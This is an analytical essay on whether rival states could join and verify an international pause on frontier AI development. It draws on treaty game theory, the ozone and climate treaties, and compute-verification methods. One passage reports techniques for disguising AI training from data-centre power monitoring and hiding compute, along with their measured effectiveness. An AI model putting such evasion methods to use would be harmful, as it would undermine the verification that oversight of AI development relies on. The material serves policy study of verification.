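Only four states join. A fifth state's payoff would fall from 4 to 1.5 if it joined. None of the four leaves, because the other three would then stop restraining themselves and every state would get 0. The treaty produces a total gain of 26, but if all ten states restrained themselves, each would get 6.5, for a total of 65.

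The ten might try to prevent this with a minimum participation clause, a rule that the treaty binds nobody until certain states, or a certain number of them, have joined. A clause requiring all ten would threaten any state that refused with getting nothing, instead of the 6.5 it would get by joining. But if one state did refuse, the other nine could still get 5.5 each by going ahead without it, so they would probably drop the clause, and the refuser would get 9. Barrett's main addition to earlier theory is the requirement that members must want to carry out their threat when the time comes.

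The same requirement means that treaties attract the most members when they achieve the least, as three versions of the ten-state example show.

| Cost of restraint | States that join | Gain for each state if all ten joined | Share of the possible total gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 8.5 | 20% |
| 3.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 40% |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 100% |

Members are afraid to leave a treaty when restraint is barely worthwhile, because one departure would ruin it for everyone. When the benefits of restraint far outweigh its burdens, even two members will continue without the others, who can therefore safely stay out.

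### Penalties and payments

A penalty on states that stay out can change the outcome. A state that joins loses 3.5 and gains 1 from its own restraint, so any penalty above 2.5 makes joining worthwhile for every state. With a penalty of 3, for example, the tenth state would get 6 by staying out and 6.5 by joining.

Trade bans hurt an outsider more when more countries impose them. If each member's ban lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.5, four members can impose a loss of only 2, which is too small to make it join, while six can impose a loss of 3. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that trade sanctions make joining resemble a coordination game, in which each state wants to join if enough others do. A minimum participation clause helps states get past the difficult early stage. If the treaty takes effect only at six members, a state can ratify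 early without ending up in a group too small to put pressure on the rest.

Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, models governments that decide in every period whether to join a treaty. In this model, benefits that members give one another speed up the treaty's formation, while benefits that reach non-members slow it down.

Members can also pay an outsider to join, which economists call a side payment. In the original example, the fifth state would lose 2.5 by joining. The four members could cover that loss by paying 0.625 each, and each would gain 1 from the fifth state's restraint. But one of the payers could then leave. The remaining three would stop paying, though they and the fifth state would still find restraint worthwhile as a group of four, and the state that left would get 4 instead of 0.875. Barrett concludes that payments alone have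 almost no effect on how much cooperation a treaty can sustain when it has to enforce itself. Payments do more when states differ and the rich ones want the treaty so much that they would act without the poor ones.

### How the Montreal Protocol used these tools

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. In the ozone treaty, concluded in Montreal in September 1987, governments agreed to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level and to halve it from mid-1998.

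The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating their own consumption, so every tonne they sold to a non-member would use up part of their allowance. Members also promised to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to ban imports of those from non-members too. A non-member could escape the import bans by showing that it was keeping to the limits, so the treaty penalised free riding rather than failure to sign.

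Members had a selfish reason to carry out the threatened trade ban. If they cut production while trade stayed open, factories could move to countries outside the treaty and sell CFCs back to members. Barrett thinks this worry is the main reason the ban was credible. An effective ban may never have to hurt anyone, and members never needed to restrict products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics.

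The treaty also had a minimum participation clause. It would take effect on 1 January 1989 only if at least 11 states or regional organisations had ratified it and they accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. So a government could ratify without worrying that its chemical industry would face limits while most of its competitors did not. The United States ratified in April 1988, and the European Community and seven of its members ratified together on 16 December, two weeks before the deadline.

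Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year could delay every limit by ten years, as long as they stayed below that level. China and India still didn't join. In June 1990 the treaty had about 60 members, which accounted for more than 90 per cent of production and consumption, so they could have continued without China and India. But more than a third of the world's people lived in those two countries, and most of them did not yet own a refrigerator.

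### How China and India came in

The members met in London that month to tighten the treaty. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records complaints from developing countries. One said it had to turn investors away because of its CFC quota. Another worried that rich countries would forbid exports of the old technology while claiming they could not make their companies share the new one.

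The members responded by creating a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of complying. Its committee had seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries, so the donors could not run it alone. An earlier UNEP working paper had estimated that existing members would need about $120 million over three years, plus another $100 million to $120 million if China, India, Brazil and others joined. Some donors tied their offers to participation. Britain, for example, pledged at least $9 million and promised $15 million if other major consumers joined. The Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990) put the fund at up to $240 million for the first three years, a quarter of it from the United States.

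China and India also gained some protection against broken promises of aid. In the amended treaty, members acknowledged that poorer countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving money and technology. A country that did not receive enough could notify the other members, who could not start proceedings against it until they had considered the matter.

China's delegate said he would recommend that his government ratify the amended text. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, said the changes met many of her country's concerns and made a similar promise. China joined on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992, according to UNEP's *Status of ratification/accession/acceptance/approval of the agreements* (2004). When China announced its decision, the members raised the fund to $200 million, according to a British minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1991). The Multilateral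 Fund lists a budget of $510 million for 1994 to 1996, more than three times the $160 million for the first three years.

The effects of the money and the trade ban are hard to separate because China and India faced both. The London meeting had also extended the ban, so from 1993 no member could export the chemicals to a non-member. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, attributes the treaty's success to the negotiations that led to the fund and to rules on transferring technology. The timing supports this, since both countries announced their change of mind as members settled the terms of payment. Barrett puts more weight on trade sanctions as the deterrent, and thinks the payments made it fair to use that threat against poor countries.

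The ozone treaty had an advantage that negotiators could not have created. Barrett argues that the benefits of a ban so far exceeded its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The rich members therefore did not have to persuade each other to make a sacrifice, and could concentrate on bringing in poorer countries and keeping production from moving there. By contrast, few governments think halting AI development would be worthwhile if they did it alone.

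The members could also tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of consumption could adjust the reductions for everyone. At their London meeting, they moved from halving CFC use to ending it by 2000 in industrial countries.

### Cheating in eastern China

Barrett argues that a treaty that can keep states from leaving should also be able to keep them from cheating, because the worst a cheat can do is behave like an outsider. Barrett gives the example of Russia, which warned in the 1990s that it would miss its deadlines under the Montreal Protocol. The other members hinted that they might restrict its trade, and the threat worked. But neither the example nor Barrett's model covers secret cheating, since Russia had announced its problem and the model assumes that every state can see what the others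 are doing.

China officially stopped making CFCs in 2007, and countries were reporting almost no production worldwide. But in 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual global emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, since 2012. Old refrigerators and buildings still leaked the gas, but those leaks should have been declining, so someone was apparently making it again.

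Researchers located much of the source using measurements taken outside China. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma measure air that blows in from the continent. Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues combined the readings with weather models that trace where the air has been. In 2019 they estimated that CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had risen from about 6,400 tonnes a year in 2008 to 2012 to about 13,400 in 2014 to 2017. The increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal substitutes.

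Chinese officials said their inspectors had found too little illegal production to account for the measurements. But they closed illegal plants, prosecuted some operators and promised more monitoring. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes, below the earlier level, and global emissions were back near their average for 2008 to 2012. The extra emissions probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only briefly.

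Beijing gained little from this cheating and may not have known its extent, so it could correct the problem without giving up anything it valued. The method also has limits. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* used measurements from Gosan to study one of the chemicals that replaced CFC-11 in foam. It estimated that eastern China accounted for about a third of the global rise from 2017 to 2020, but the true share could have been anywhere from none to all of it. Gosan also detects little from western China. More stations closer to the source help, but they need the host country's consent. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*, a study of another ozone-depleting chemical, used two such stations in Zhejiang province.

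### Why the same approach failed at Kyoto

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto climate conference, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against signing any treaty that limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions unless developing countries also took on scheduled commitments in the same period. The resolution also opposed any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol nevertheless set targets for industrial countries and none for China or India. President Clinton's government signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

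Kyoto's exemption for developing countries was defensible, since industrial countries had produced most past emissions and were much richer. The ozone treaty had also given developing countries easier terms, but it set a date when their limits would begin, which Kyoto did not. By about 2006 China was emitting more carbon dioxide than the United States.

Under its minimum participation clause, the Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 states had ratified it, including industrial countries with 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent, so once it refused to ratify, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which had about 17 per cent. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. Such a clause reassures states that join early, but it also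 lets a large holdout demand concessions.

The Kyoto Protocol had no penalty for staying out and little penalty for breaking its limits. Barrett complained in 2000 that the negotiators had focused on targets and paid hardly any attention to participation or enforcement, and he warned that the treaty might not take effect or might not last. It took effect in February 2005, but Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it was leaving and faced no penalty.

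Senators had also feared that factories would move to countries without emissions limits, a problem economists call carbon leakage. The evidence that this happens is mixed. Comparisons of countries with and without Kyoto targets suggest that the targets cut domestic emissions by about 7 per cent but did not reduce the emissions from producing the goods people consumed, because imports from countries without targets made up the difference. Studies of multinational companies in the European Union's carbon market have found little sign that they moved emissions abroad, but those companies had less reason to move because they received many of their permits free.

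A trade ban like Montreal's would have been much harder to apply to carbon, because making almost anything emits greenhouse gases, while only some products contained CFCs. Barrett thought it practically impossible to work out the emissions behind each traded good. The European Union has since tried a narrower version. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement and a few other goods have owed a charge for carbon emissions, unless the producer has already paid a carbon price at home. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, but it had planned to do so for years, so the European charge was at most one reason.

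### From limits to pledges

The Paris Agreement of 2015 brought in nearly every country by letting each choose its own target. Countries must submit a new pledge every five years and report on their progress, but they face no penalty under the agreement for missing their targets. China and the United States had prepared the way in November 2014, when Xi Jinping and Barack Obama announced their targets together, which let each leader tell critics at home that the other was acting too. The two countries also joined on the same day in September 2016, which helped the agreement reach, within a year of its adoption, the 55 countries and 55 per cent of global emissions it needed to take effect.

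This approach is unstable when governments change. Donald Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2020, Joe Biden brought it back in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. No other member left in response to the first American withdrawal, perhaps because the agreement required so little that they had nothing to gain by leaving.

Barrett described this kind of bargain before Paris. Even if every state joins a weak treaty, members can still free ride by contributing too little. But Barrett thought a broad, shallow treaty might suit climate change better than a strict one with few members, because cutting emissions costs less in total when more countries take part. For AI, the Paris model would probably produce something like the summit declarations, which many states signed but which set very few limits.

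A stricter climate agreement did succeed as an amendment to the ozone treaty. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but are powerful greenhouse gases. Rich countries had to start cutting in 2019, China had to freeze its use in 2024, and India has until 2028. From 2033 members may not trade the chemicals with countries that stay out. China and India both joined in 2021, and the US Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. The senators who voted for it accepted later deadlines for China because China had no deadlines at all under Kyoto. American chemical companies had also developed substitutes and wanted to sell them, which helped at least as much.

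### A norm without a treaty

Scientists and governments sometimes restrain a technology without a treaty that binds the countries most able to use it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Their children could inherit the changes. A Council of Europe convention prohibited such edits, but it bound only some European states. The broader restraint came from a shared professional norm. At a 2015 summit organised by the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its American and British counterparts, scientists had agreed that it would be irresponsible to edit embryos for pregnancy until the method was safe and society broadly accepted it.

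The norm did not stop He, and China's 2003 guidelines forbade the procedure but carried no clear criminal penalty. Officials suspended his work within days, though, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant gene-edited embryos. International criticism probably contributed to this response, as did alarm inside China, where more than a hundred scientists had condemned the experiment.

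This case gives some support to the idea that states enforce norms they helped to write. But it was an easy test of China's willingness to enforce them, because the experiment embarrassed the government and offered it no strategic advantage. The experiment also became public because He announced it himself. A laboratory that secretly trained a forbidden AI model would have good reason to stay quiet, and its government might want to keep the model.

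### Which treaties work

Case studies can mislead, because writers tend to choose famous successes and failures. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues tried to correct for this by reviewing 82 studies that had measured treaties' effects. They found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. The main exceptions were treaties on trade and finance. Of the design features they examined, which included reporting rules and oversight bodies, only enforcement mechanisms seemed to make treaties more effective.

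In a 2013 analysis of about 200 environmental treaties, Thomas Bernauer and colleagues found that states were less likely to join a treaty if its obligations were specific, and more likely to join if it offered assistance. Negotiators who want a strict treaty with wide membership may therefore have to fund assistance, as the ozone negotiators did.

Both findings need care because states choose which treaties to join. A government may sign a treaty that requires only what it already intended to do, and the treaty will then appear to work. In 1997, James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued that the early cuts in CFCs looked much like what countries would have made voluntarily. The same problem complicates an older dispute that Barrett describes. Abram and Antonia Chayes thought that states keep most of their treaty promises without sanctions because international law requires it. George Downs and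 colleagues replied that states keep these promises because they avoid making difficult ones. In Barrett's model, even states that always comply still face the harder decision of whether to join, and the number that join hardly changes.

Enforcement may look more effective than it is because states accept penalties most readily in trade agreements, where each member can withdraw a benefit from a state that cheats. The Montreal Protocol's members could do something similar by closing their markets. If a treaty makes everyone safer, its members can't withhold that safety from outsiders, so they would have to add a benefit that they can withhold.

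### When the outsider gains power

An agreement on AI has one advantage over those on ozone and climate, because very few states need to join for it to cover most frontier development. Gan counts this and a large shared stake in favour of a pause between the two leading powers. Barrett also finds that two states can always sustain full cooperation in the model. If each state loses 1.5 by restraining itself, and its restraint gives both states a benefit of 1, they get 0.5 each by cooperating. If one leaves, the other would get −0.5 by carrying on, so it stops too, and both get 0. The agreement needs no trade penalty, because each state can credibly threaten to stop if the other does.

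The ozone treaty and an AI pause differ mainly in what an outsider gains. A company or country outside the ozone treaty could make money by selling cheap CFCs, but the members could still protect the ozone layer without it. A state outside an AI pause may gain power over the members. Suppose, in the ten-state example, that the only outsider gains an additional advantage worth 10 and each of the nine members loses 6. A trade penalty of 3 would no longer bring the outsider in, because the penalty would have to exceed 12.5. The members would each get −0.5 instead of 5.5, so they would have to end their pause, whereas nine ozone members would have carried on.

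The members of the ozone treaty took about six years to discover and trace the new CFC-11, and could still fix the problem. The members of an AI pause would have to act faster, because in that time an outsider might become strong enough to ignore a penalty or to retaliate.

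## Can rivals check each other well enough for an agreement to hold?

A state that joins a pause risks having a rival that also signs but keeps working in secret. Verification reduces this risk only if it uncovers the secret work while there is still time to respond. Finding a forbidden project after ten months does not help if the project needed only nine to overtake the states that paused. A government that expects to find out too late gains little by joining, even if it wants everyone to stop. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI for this reason.

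Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check what the chips they know about are doing and make sure that nobody has a large stock of chips they don't know about.

### Finding the chips

Both tasks start from hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that large clusters of chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

New chips are the easiest to track. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies make the special memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the essential lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. No international body does this today. China also makes advanced chips, so a complete register would require inspectors in Chinese factories.

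Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Epoch AI used sales records and other public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. But the large data centres in its catalogue house only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

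Rivals can find each other's big data centres by looking for cooling equipment in satellite images. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a much smaller building stands out. The one study behind Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate tested a program that classifies satellite images. The program found every data centre in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts, but none of the smaller ones.

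How much this matters depends on what an agreement forbids. Four draft agreements compared by Koopmanschap and Barten would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 arithmetic operations. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would need to reach each limit, assuming every chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (about 40 per cent of an Nvidia H100's peak speed).

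| H100 chips | Power | Visible signs | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | About 800 years |

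The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the strictest limit. A site that satellites would probably miss could exceed it within a month. Even 10,000 chips would take eight years to exceed the loosest limit, so a hidden site would have to be very large to matter. A high limit therefore makes verification much easier, but it will not stay safe for long, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of computing.

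A state can also try to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Electricity records might reveal some of them, since a data centre draws nearly constant power. But a government could withhold the records, and a site drawing 0.1 megawatts would look like one of millions of ordinary business customers.

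### Checking what known chips are doing

Most people would want a pause to let them keep using existing models. Inspectors at a declared data centre would then have to tell training apart from inference (running a finished model for its users).

A power meter may be enough to detect AI training in a data centre. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data centre's main supply and wrote a program to follow the rhythm as it drifts. The program detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time.

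Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising the training. Only one worked well, varying the amount of work in each cycle extremely widely. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute readings, but the program still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs over a full day. In small tests, the disguise also required roughly two to three and a half times as much computing power to produce an equally good model. These results are encouraging for a cheap device that the operator does not control. However, the power data came from a simulation, and the program also flags other work with a similar rhythm.

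The meter in that study shows what kind of computation is running. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much computation an operator could hide, given a set of power readings. Inspectors would need both methods, because an operator could declare one training run and carry out a bigger one.

A developer could also keep records of a training run and let inspectors repeat a random sample of its steps. If the recorded code and data produced the model, the repeated steps should give the same results. Baker and colleagues list forged records as an unsolved problem, because a developer might design code and data to pass the check. Inspectors would also need their own secure computers to repeat the steps.

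The most ambitious idea is hardware that reports its own use. Some AI chips already have features that restrict which software they run and protect data during processing. Engineers could extend these so that a chip keeps a confidential log, or attach separate devices that record what chips send to each other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes devices that would certify that a training run met agreed rules without revealing its details. These devices would reveal nothing about data centres that did not have them. China and America would also have good reason to suspect reporting chips designed or made in the other country.

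### Asking the people involved

A secret project needs staff, and any of them might talk. Governments could set up whistleblower programmes without new technology. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) takes as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests adding asylum for a whistleblower's family.

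Human sources have a mixed record. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from a defector, but only after about fifteen years. An AI project might need fewer people, and could finish long before one of them decided to leave. Interviews with researchers are also a weak check, because inspectors cannot reliably tell when someone is lying.

International inspectors could also visit suspicious sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members the right to demand such a visit anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this right, so it is hard to know whether a great power would admit the inspectors.

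| Method | What it could show | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Data centres above about 10 megawatts | In use |
| Chip register | Where new chips go | Feasible, but no treaty body keeps one |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Hidden projects and orders to cheat | Available, with unpredictable results |
| Inspectors | How many chips a site has and whether they are on | Normal in other treaties, not yet tried for AI |
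| Power meters | Whether chips are training a model | Tested in simulation |
| Repeating recorded steps | Whether a developer's account of a run is true | Proposal with unsolved problems |
| Reporting hardware | Which models, data and code chips used | Basic features exist, treaty versions do not |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that rules for AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, but expect that states could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Both judgements depend on investment that neither China nor the United States has promised.

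### Better algorithms

Developers can improve AI without using more chips by finding better ways to train it. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic advances used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024. Researchers had developed about half of those advances with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could find every group of eight chips in the world.

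But many ideas that work in a small model fail in a big one, and researchers need larger experiments to learn which ones still work. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, too, probably tens of thousands. Scher proposes that inspectors work inside the main companies, as American regulators do at every nuclear power plant, and that AI tools screen the companies' code for forbidden research. Making the research illegal would deter most people. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

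AI will make this kind of checking harder, because once models do most AI research, a secret project will need fewer people and so have fewer potential whistleblowers. A limit on research is therefore much harder to verify than a limit on large training runs, and the difference will probably grow.

### When openness is dangerous

Even if inspectors could solve all these technical problems, a state might still refuse to let them in. An inspector who visits a base to look for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this danger is the main reason rivals so seldom limit their weapons.

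In their model, one state may arm secretly and the other monitors it. Monitoring must make detection likely enough to deter cheating, but reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness meets both conditions. If openness did not weaken the monitored state militarily, the two states could always find such a level, however tempting cheating was, and detection would not have to be certain.

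Coe and Vaynman support this with several cases. Iraq had suspended its work on weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use their findings to overthrow him. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Britain feared that inspections of its army and air force would expose its weaknesses. These cases fit the argument well, although governments also had other reasons for refusing.

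The conflict between openness and security is worst when the forbidden activity is small, quick, similar to civilian work, or close to other secrets. A large data centre takes a long time to build and looks different from ordinary civilian buildings, so states can find it without much cooperation. Inside, however, a forbidden training run looks much like permitted work and uses the same machines. The building may also hold other secrets, such as customers' private data, military projects and the company's training methods.

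Inspections are riskier for AI than they were for nuclear weapons, because an inspector in a data centre might copy a model's weights, while an American inspector counting Soviet warheads could not take one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) estimates that such a theft could wipe out years of a country's technological advantage. A country that is behind could therefore gain more from inspecting the leader than from cheating on the agreement. Inspectors would also learn how a data centre gets its power and cooling, which would help a government planning sabotage.

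America and China would fear different things from inspections. America has more valuable models to lose, but much is already public about the private companies that own most of its data centres. The Chinese state is more secretive, and its officials might worry about what inspectors would learn about the government and the armed forces. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for closed states.

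Some verification methods expose much less than others. A power meter on a supply cable, for example, cannot copy model weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors visit only the largest clusters and check a random sample of chips for tampering with the remote monitors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, which would leave fewer secrets near the places inspectors visit.

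AI's civilian uses make arms control harder. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, observe that states want to curb costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian technology. Katzke and Futerman accept that the need for openness makes arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed. But they think a halt to superintelligence development could succeed even if inspections exposed some secrets, because racing to build it would be so dangerous.

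### How much monitoring is enough?

Monitoring doesn't have to catch every violation, a point that *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes about hardware. States that secretly break an agreement want to stay hidden, so a good chance of exposure may deter them even if some forbidden work remains possible. Gan calculates how high that chance must be.

In Gan's game, the leader and the follower have agreed to pause, and each decides whether to advance in secret. A country gets 3.2 if it advances and its rival does not respond, 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma.

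With monitoring, a country that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own programme. The threat is credible because restarting brings 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. If p is the chance of timely discovery, a country that cheats can expect

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2.

The expected payoff from cheating is no higher than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement once p, the chance of being caught, reaches 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 per cent. Verification could therefore miss about two in three violations and still remove the average gain from cheating.

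The time available for discovery is the response window. In the example, the follower would need 12 months to overtake a halted leader, so the leader has 12 months to notice and restart. Suppose that discoveries come at random, at an average rate of m a month. The chance of at least one within w months is 1 − e^(−m × w), and it reaches 32 per cent when

m = 0.383 / w.

For a window of 12 months, m is 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average.

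Monitoring at rate m reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept a monitoring rate above 1.5 / 27, or 0.056. At that rate, monitoring can deter cheating only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.056, or 6.9 months.

The window shrinks during the pause even if everyone complies. Neither side's models improve, but both countries keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later has more chips and overtakes sooner.

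| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of the monitoring needed | Payoff from the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0. The agreement stops being a better option than racing at month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the two governments would rather race than accept the burden of inspections.

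How long the agreement can last depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, it can last until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, and at double the cost it cannot begin. Delay matters almost as much. If a government needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a violation, the agreement can last only until month 10.9. The countries can also promise to do the same amount of safety research and verify that they do. In the example, this extends the agreement to month 25.5 because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable.

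The follower's catch-up time is shorter when rivals are more alike. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, less than the 6.9 months needed, so no agreement could start at the original cost. This result of Gan's counts against the expectation that an agreement will become easier once China has caught up. It also conflicts with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that a follower accepts limits only after drawing level.

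### What the game leaves out

The dates are much less certain than their decimals suggest, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and nobody has measured either. The game also assumes that every violation discovered is genuine. Real inspectors would raise false alarms, and a government that restarted its programme after one would destroy an agreement that everyone was keeping.

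A frightened government may not be satisfied with deterrence that works on average. If it wanted a 90 per cent chance of catching a breakout within 12 months, monitoring would cost 5.2 by the same formula, more than three times what the agreement is worth. The most the two countries would pay for monitoring would give them about a 49 per cent chance.

Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. But in the fuller model, a leader that restarted on schedule would still finish first, so the follower's cheating would matter only if the follower could use its temporary lead. The leader might cheat as well, and Gan assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond. If that response time also shrinks as computing power grows, the agreement could end at month 12.4.

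Negotiators could limit the assumed growth in computing power. Two of the draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap chip production. If both countries stopped adding chips during the pause, a secret project would have no more chips to use in the second year than in the first, and the window would stay much the same. A cap would be expensive for the chip industry, but inspectors could check it at a few factories.

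In the game, the cost of monitoring includes only resources, not the exposure of secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. If the secrets inspectors might learn were worth as much to each country as the inspections cost, the total cost would double, and the countries in Gan's example would never agree. Methods that reveal few secrets, such as power meters, may therefore help an agreement more than better inspections that reveal many.

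### What can be checked today

A declaration contains almost nothing to check beyond who signed it.

States that share a warning channel can test whether the other side answers, but they cannot tell whether it has failed to report an accident unless the damage reaches computers in other countries or an employee discloses it.

Rivals can partly verify shared testing. Once a company releases a model, foreign governments can test it themselves, as American officials did with DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. But foreign governments cannot confirm which tests the company ran before release, or which models it keeps for its own use.

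Limits on how AI is used are the hardest to check. No satellite or power meter can show whether an officer approved a target or merely watched a machine choose it. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the Shenzhen understanding both rely entirely on each government's word.

How easily rivals can verify a limit on AI development depends on its form. Governments can already see most very large data centres under construction, and inspectors could confirm that the chips at a known site are switched off. Inspectors cannot yet prove that chips in use are only running existing models for customers. A complete shutdown of declared sites would therefore be easier to verify today than a pause that kept existing models running, although far fewer people would accept it. The think tank IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now. The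 two governments could begin by putting power meters on one data centre in each country, which would give researchers real readings to replace simulated ones.

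## How could an AI agreement be designed so that rival states join it?

Inspectors are useful only once a rival has signed, and a government signs only if it expects to be better off inside an agreement than outside it. Most of the main proposals offer states equal status, shared technology, or access to chips and markets for joining, but one relies on the threat of attack. The proposals also differ on whether China and the United States must both agree before an agreement can start.

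### A deal between the two leaders

The two most detailed plans start with the United States and China and add other countries later. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as an attempt to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project's *AI 2040* calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, and assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

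Under the draft treaty, an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Developers could train small models freely, but would need approval for training runs above 10^22 operations and could not exceed 10^24. Only members could own or run large clusters of AI chips, so a country that stayed out would lose access to them. If sanctions and export controls failed to stop a forbidden project, a member could sabotage or bomb it as a last resort, even in a country that had never joined.

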